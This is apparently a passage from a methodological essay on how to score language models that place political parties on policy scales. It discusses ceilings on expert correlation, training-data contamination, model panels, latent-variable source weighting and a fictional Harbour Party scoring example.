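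For numbered scales, Benoit and colleagues estimated the highest correlation that a model can reasonably be expected to reach with a panel of experts. They split panels at random into two halves, 1,000 times, and correlated the halves' average scores, which typically gave about 0.90. The real limit is probably higher, because half a panel is noisier than a whole one. By the standard formula for averaging, if the halves correlate at 0.90, the full panel has a reliability of about 0.95. A model that exactly matched the views of experts in general would correlate with that panel at about 0.97, the square root of its reliability. Models that reached 0.87 to 0.92 did well, but they had more room for improvement than the paper suggests. Dividing a score by a limit that is too low would make a model look better than it is, and researchers run the same risk when they adjust scores for people's own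 inconsistency.

### Circular scores

A model can share the answer key's errors because its training data included the key, because it learned from the same commentary as the people who made the key, or because those people used a similar model to help make the key.

Di Leo and colleagues checked for the first problem in Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. They searched 103 releases from 2014 to 2024 for files from the four projects that supplied their answer keys. Most of the files they could open were codebooks and other documentation, and most links to the data itself were redirected or blocked. They concluded that the risk of contamination was minimal.

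That conclusion is too strong, because the search left out ordinary web pages, such as an article quoting a party's expert score. Most developers also keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't check what else a model was trained on. Even a complete search for the scores would miss the second problem, which is that GPT-3.5 may never have been trained on the Chapel Hill data but could still have been trained on the newspapers and academic articles that the Chapel Hill experts read or wrote.

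Benoit and colleagues removed party names from the summaries before a model scored them, and the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99. But just under half of the summaries had contained a name, and the models that wrote the summaries had read the original manifestos with names included. When a manifesto didn't mention an issue, GPT-4o sometimes inferred a policy from the party's general ideology, so the party's reputation could have influenced the summary. The poor match on decentralisation is better evidence that the models weren't reciting expert scores, because recitation would have produced a close match on that issue too.

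Benoit and Laver added planetary defence against asteroids, an issue they expected no manifesto to mention. Gemini always gave this issue zero importance, although it described asteroid defence as vital when asked directly. This shows that Gemini didn't substitute its own priorities for the party's, but not that it ignored the party's reputation, since no party is known for its asteroid policy.

Material newer than a model's training data gives a cleaner test. Le Mens and Gallego (2025), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, used 899 tweets that members of the US Congress posted after GPT-4's training data ended. They recruited 597 people in November 2023 to place the tweets between left and right, so GPT-4 could not have seen the tweets or the ratings. The best models' placements still correlated very highly with people's. This kind of test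 works well for measuring how a model reads texts, but less well for measuring what it knows about parties, because most parties barely move between elections and a model can do well on a new answer key by remembering an old one.

The third problem will grow as researchers use models to produce party positions cheaply. If a benchmark used those positions as its answer key, it would reward a model for interpreting manifestos the way GPT-4o or Claude did. Di Leo and colleagues also warn of "self-contamination", where published scores from one model become training data for the next.

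Agreement among models can mislead, because models that have memorized the same things can agree closely and still differ from scores based on documents. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (Gara, 2026), nine models placed parties from the Middle East and North Africa on scales from −10 to +10, working from memory. The average gap between one model and the others was about 2 points. In a small pilot, one model also placed parties after reading documents about them, and its new scores differed from its earlier ones by an average of 3.7 points.

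### Separate scores and suitable keys

When sources disagree, the simplest response is to score the AI against each one and publish all the scores. Differences between the scores can suggest where an error comes from. In Atkinson and Saproza's test, Gemini recommended the AfD to 29% of German voters, while the calculation from expert placements gave 19%. If repeating the calculation with positions from the Wahl-O-Mat raised the AfD's share towards 29%, the choice of source would account for part of the gap.

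Scoring the AI separately against each source takes more work, because every answer key has to cover the same parties, year and questions. It also lets a developer advertise whichever score is highest. Averaging the scores would prevent that, but would again hide which kind of evidence the AI had matched.

When the AI has one clear purpose, a tester can choose the answer key to suit it, such as voting records for an AI that helps lobbyists predict votes. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* simulated Swiss lawmakers to write statements that included views missing from their party's official communications. Because those communications lacked the views the statements were meant to add, the answer key was the range of viewpoints within the party. The simulated statements often covered more of these viewpoints than the official ones did, mainly for parties of the left and centre.

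The prompt has to define what is being scored in the same way as the answer key. In Gara's study, one model first placed Israel's Likud at +4 for commitment to liberal democracy, apparently because the party takes part in elections. Given a definition that also covered conduct in power, the model placed it at −3. Both answers could be reasonable, but only the second addressed the question the researcher had in mind.

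Choosing an answer key doesn't remove the errors in it. Researchers could also pick the most favourable key after seeing the results, so they should announce their choice beforehand. General-purpose chatbots have too many uses for one key to suit them all.

### Estimating each source's errors

Statisticians can sometimes work out how accurate several sources are without knowing any of the right answers. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a widely used method that starts with a provisional set of answers, such as the majority's, and counts how often each source departs from it. The method then revises the answers, giving more weight to the more reliable sources, and repeats the counting and revising until the results settle. Researchers call this a latent-variable model because it treats the true answer as a hidden quantity behind the sources' answers.

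A simplified version for three sources and yes-or-no questions shows why this can work. For each pair of sources, let *c* be twice their rate of agreement minus 1. If the sources make independent errors, and are equally likely to err in either direction, then:

Accuracy of source 1 = (1 + √(*c*₁₂ × *c*₁₃ / *c*₂₃)) / 2

Suppose a party's questionnaire answers are right on 90% of questions, its legislators' votes on 80% and a survey of its members on 70%. The questionnaire agrees with the votes on 74% of questions and with the survey on 66%, and the votes agree with the survey on 62%. The three values of *c* are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and the formula correctly gives the questionnaire an accuracy of 90%.

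Now suppose the members take their opinions from the legislators, including the errors, so these two sources agree 80% of the time instead of 62%.

| Source | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| Legislators' votes | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| Members | 70% | 70% | 82% |

The method now ranks the best source last, because it counts agreement between the other two as evidence that they are right. Experts and voters who follow the same news could cause the same error.

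The Varieties of Democracy project, which measures democracy around the world, uses a more elaborate model of this kind. According to Gara, it estimates how reliable each expert is and how they use the scale, along with the position being measured. The method assumes a single true answer, so it suits experts who have all answered the same question much better than it suits a mixture of manifestos, votes and member surveys. If a party promised one thing and did another, the model would treat an accurate record of one or the other as a mistake.

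### The model as one rater among several

Gara proposes treating a language model as one fallible expert on a panel instead of as an authority. The proposal is meant for places where the usual answer keys barely exist, such as the Middle East and North Africa, where many important parties publish no manifesto and appear in no expert survey.

The panel's nine models, from eight developers, scored 80 parties separately. Where several scores are available, the dataset publishes their median as the party's position, with a measure of their spread. If the scores differ widely, as they did for about 5% of positions, it gives a range. It also records a party's declared position separately from its conduct in power on questions such as press freedom where the two often differ.

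Keeping the individual scores matters most when a panel splits. On support for the existing regime, five models placed Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the group that overthrew Syria's government in 2024 and now rules the country, at −9 or −10. The other four placed it at +7 or +8. The facts in their explanations were the same, but "the regime" meant the old government in some and the new one in others. An answer key with only the median of the nine scores would have put the group at −9, and a sensible answer of +7 or +8 would have counted as badly wrong.

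The panel is cheap, but its members are not independent. Their scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Gara stresses that this agreement shows reliability, not validity, because the models could all have absorbed the same slant from English-language media. Models from the United States and China disagreed with each other barely more than models from the same country did, but that doesn't rule out a bias shared by all nine. Human experts have not yet checked the scores.

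A tester who uses such a panel as a key should leave out the AI being tested and other models from the same developer. Human raters should also score at least a sample of the parties, because adding models, like adding experts, won't correct an error they all share. Benoit and Laver advise against building measures from a model's general knowledge, because nobody can trace that knowledge to a source. Their advice applies to making keys, and tests of chatbots still have to include questions without documents because many people use chatbots that way.

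### Credit for order and for disagreement

Sources sometimes disagree only about how far along a scale the parties stand, not about their order. Corti and Siraj dealt with this by reporting rank correlation separately from the average difference in level. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, as in the earlier test where models could identify which party emphasised an issue most but not how much of its manifesto the issue filled. Reporting both takes almost no extra work once a tester has scores for several parties.

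An AI can score well on ordering parties while knowing little more than which party family each belongs to. The parties in that study ranged from Spain's Vox, at 0.2 for environmental protection, to green and left-wing parties at over 4. Ordering parties within a family, or parties that experts place close together, would be a harder and more informative test.

Other disagreements can be part of what the AI has to know. The tester can then ask the AI what each source shows and mark each answer separately. This takes longer and works only for sources the tester has checked.

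A tester who asks an AI whether the sources disagree on each question can average the share of real disagreements that the AI finds with the share of agreements that it recognises. If the score counted only the disagreements found, an AI could succeed by always saying yes. If the sources disagree on 20 of 100 questions, that AI would find all 20 disagreements but also report 80 that don't exist. Averaging the two shares would give it 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

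### The Harbour Party's score

In the fictional Harbour Party, headquarters supported rent caps, legislators voted against them, and 55% of members opposed them. Experts placed the party at 5.2 out of 10, and the manifesto didn't mention rent caps. Suppose one AI replies only that the party agrees with rent caps, and another correctly reports what each source shows.

| Way of scoring | AI that replies "agree" | AI that reports each source |
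|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | Right on the questionnaire, wrong on experts, votes and members | Right on all four |
| Key for what the party told voters | Right | Right |
| Key for how its legislators voted | Wrong | Right |
| One combined key | Wrong | No single answer to mark |

The combined key uses the questionnaire, votes and members, with the accuracies from the example above. If their errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the weights for "agree" and "disagree" are:

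Agree: 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054

Disagree: 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056

That gives a 51% probability that "disagree" is the correct answer. The mistaken accuracies that resulted from shared errors raise this probability to 98%, even though the sources haven't changed.

A panel of models would add little here unless the models had access to the party's documents. If five answered "agree" and four "disagree", the tester should record a split and look for the reason. Some answers might be based on the questionnaire and others on the vote.

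To score the order of parties separately from their level, a tester needs other parties for comparison. Suppose experts place the Harbour Party at 5.2 and two rivals at 2 and 8, while an AI places the Harbour Party at 6.7 and the rivals at 3.5 and 9.5. The AI gets the order right but places every party 1.5 points too favourable to rent caps. If the tester then converts the scores into three answers, 6.7 might count as "agree" and 5.2 as "neutral". The tester would then mark the AI wrong about the Harbour Party because of a shift that affects all three parties equally.

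For a public test, it is probably best to ask the AI separately what headquarters answered, how the legislators voted and what most members think, and to publish a score for each. The tester could also ask members whether the AI's account includes their own view. The question about the majority should carry less weight than the others or be left out, because a 55% majority is too narrow to rely on.
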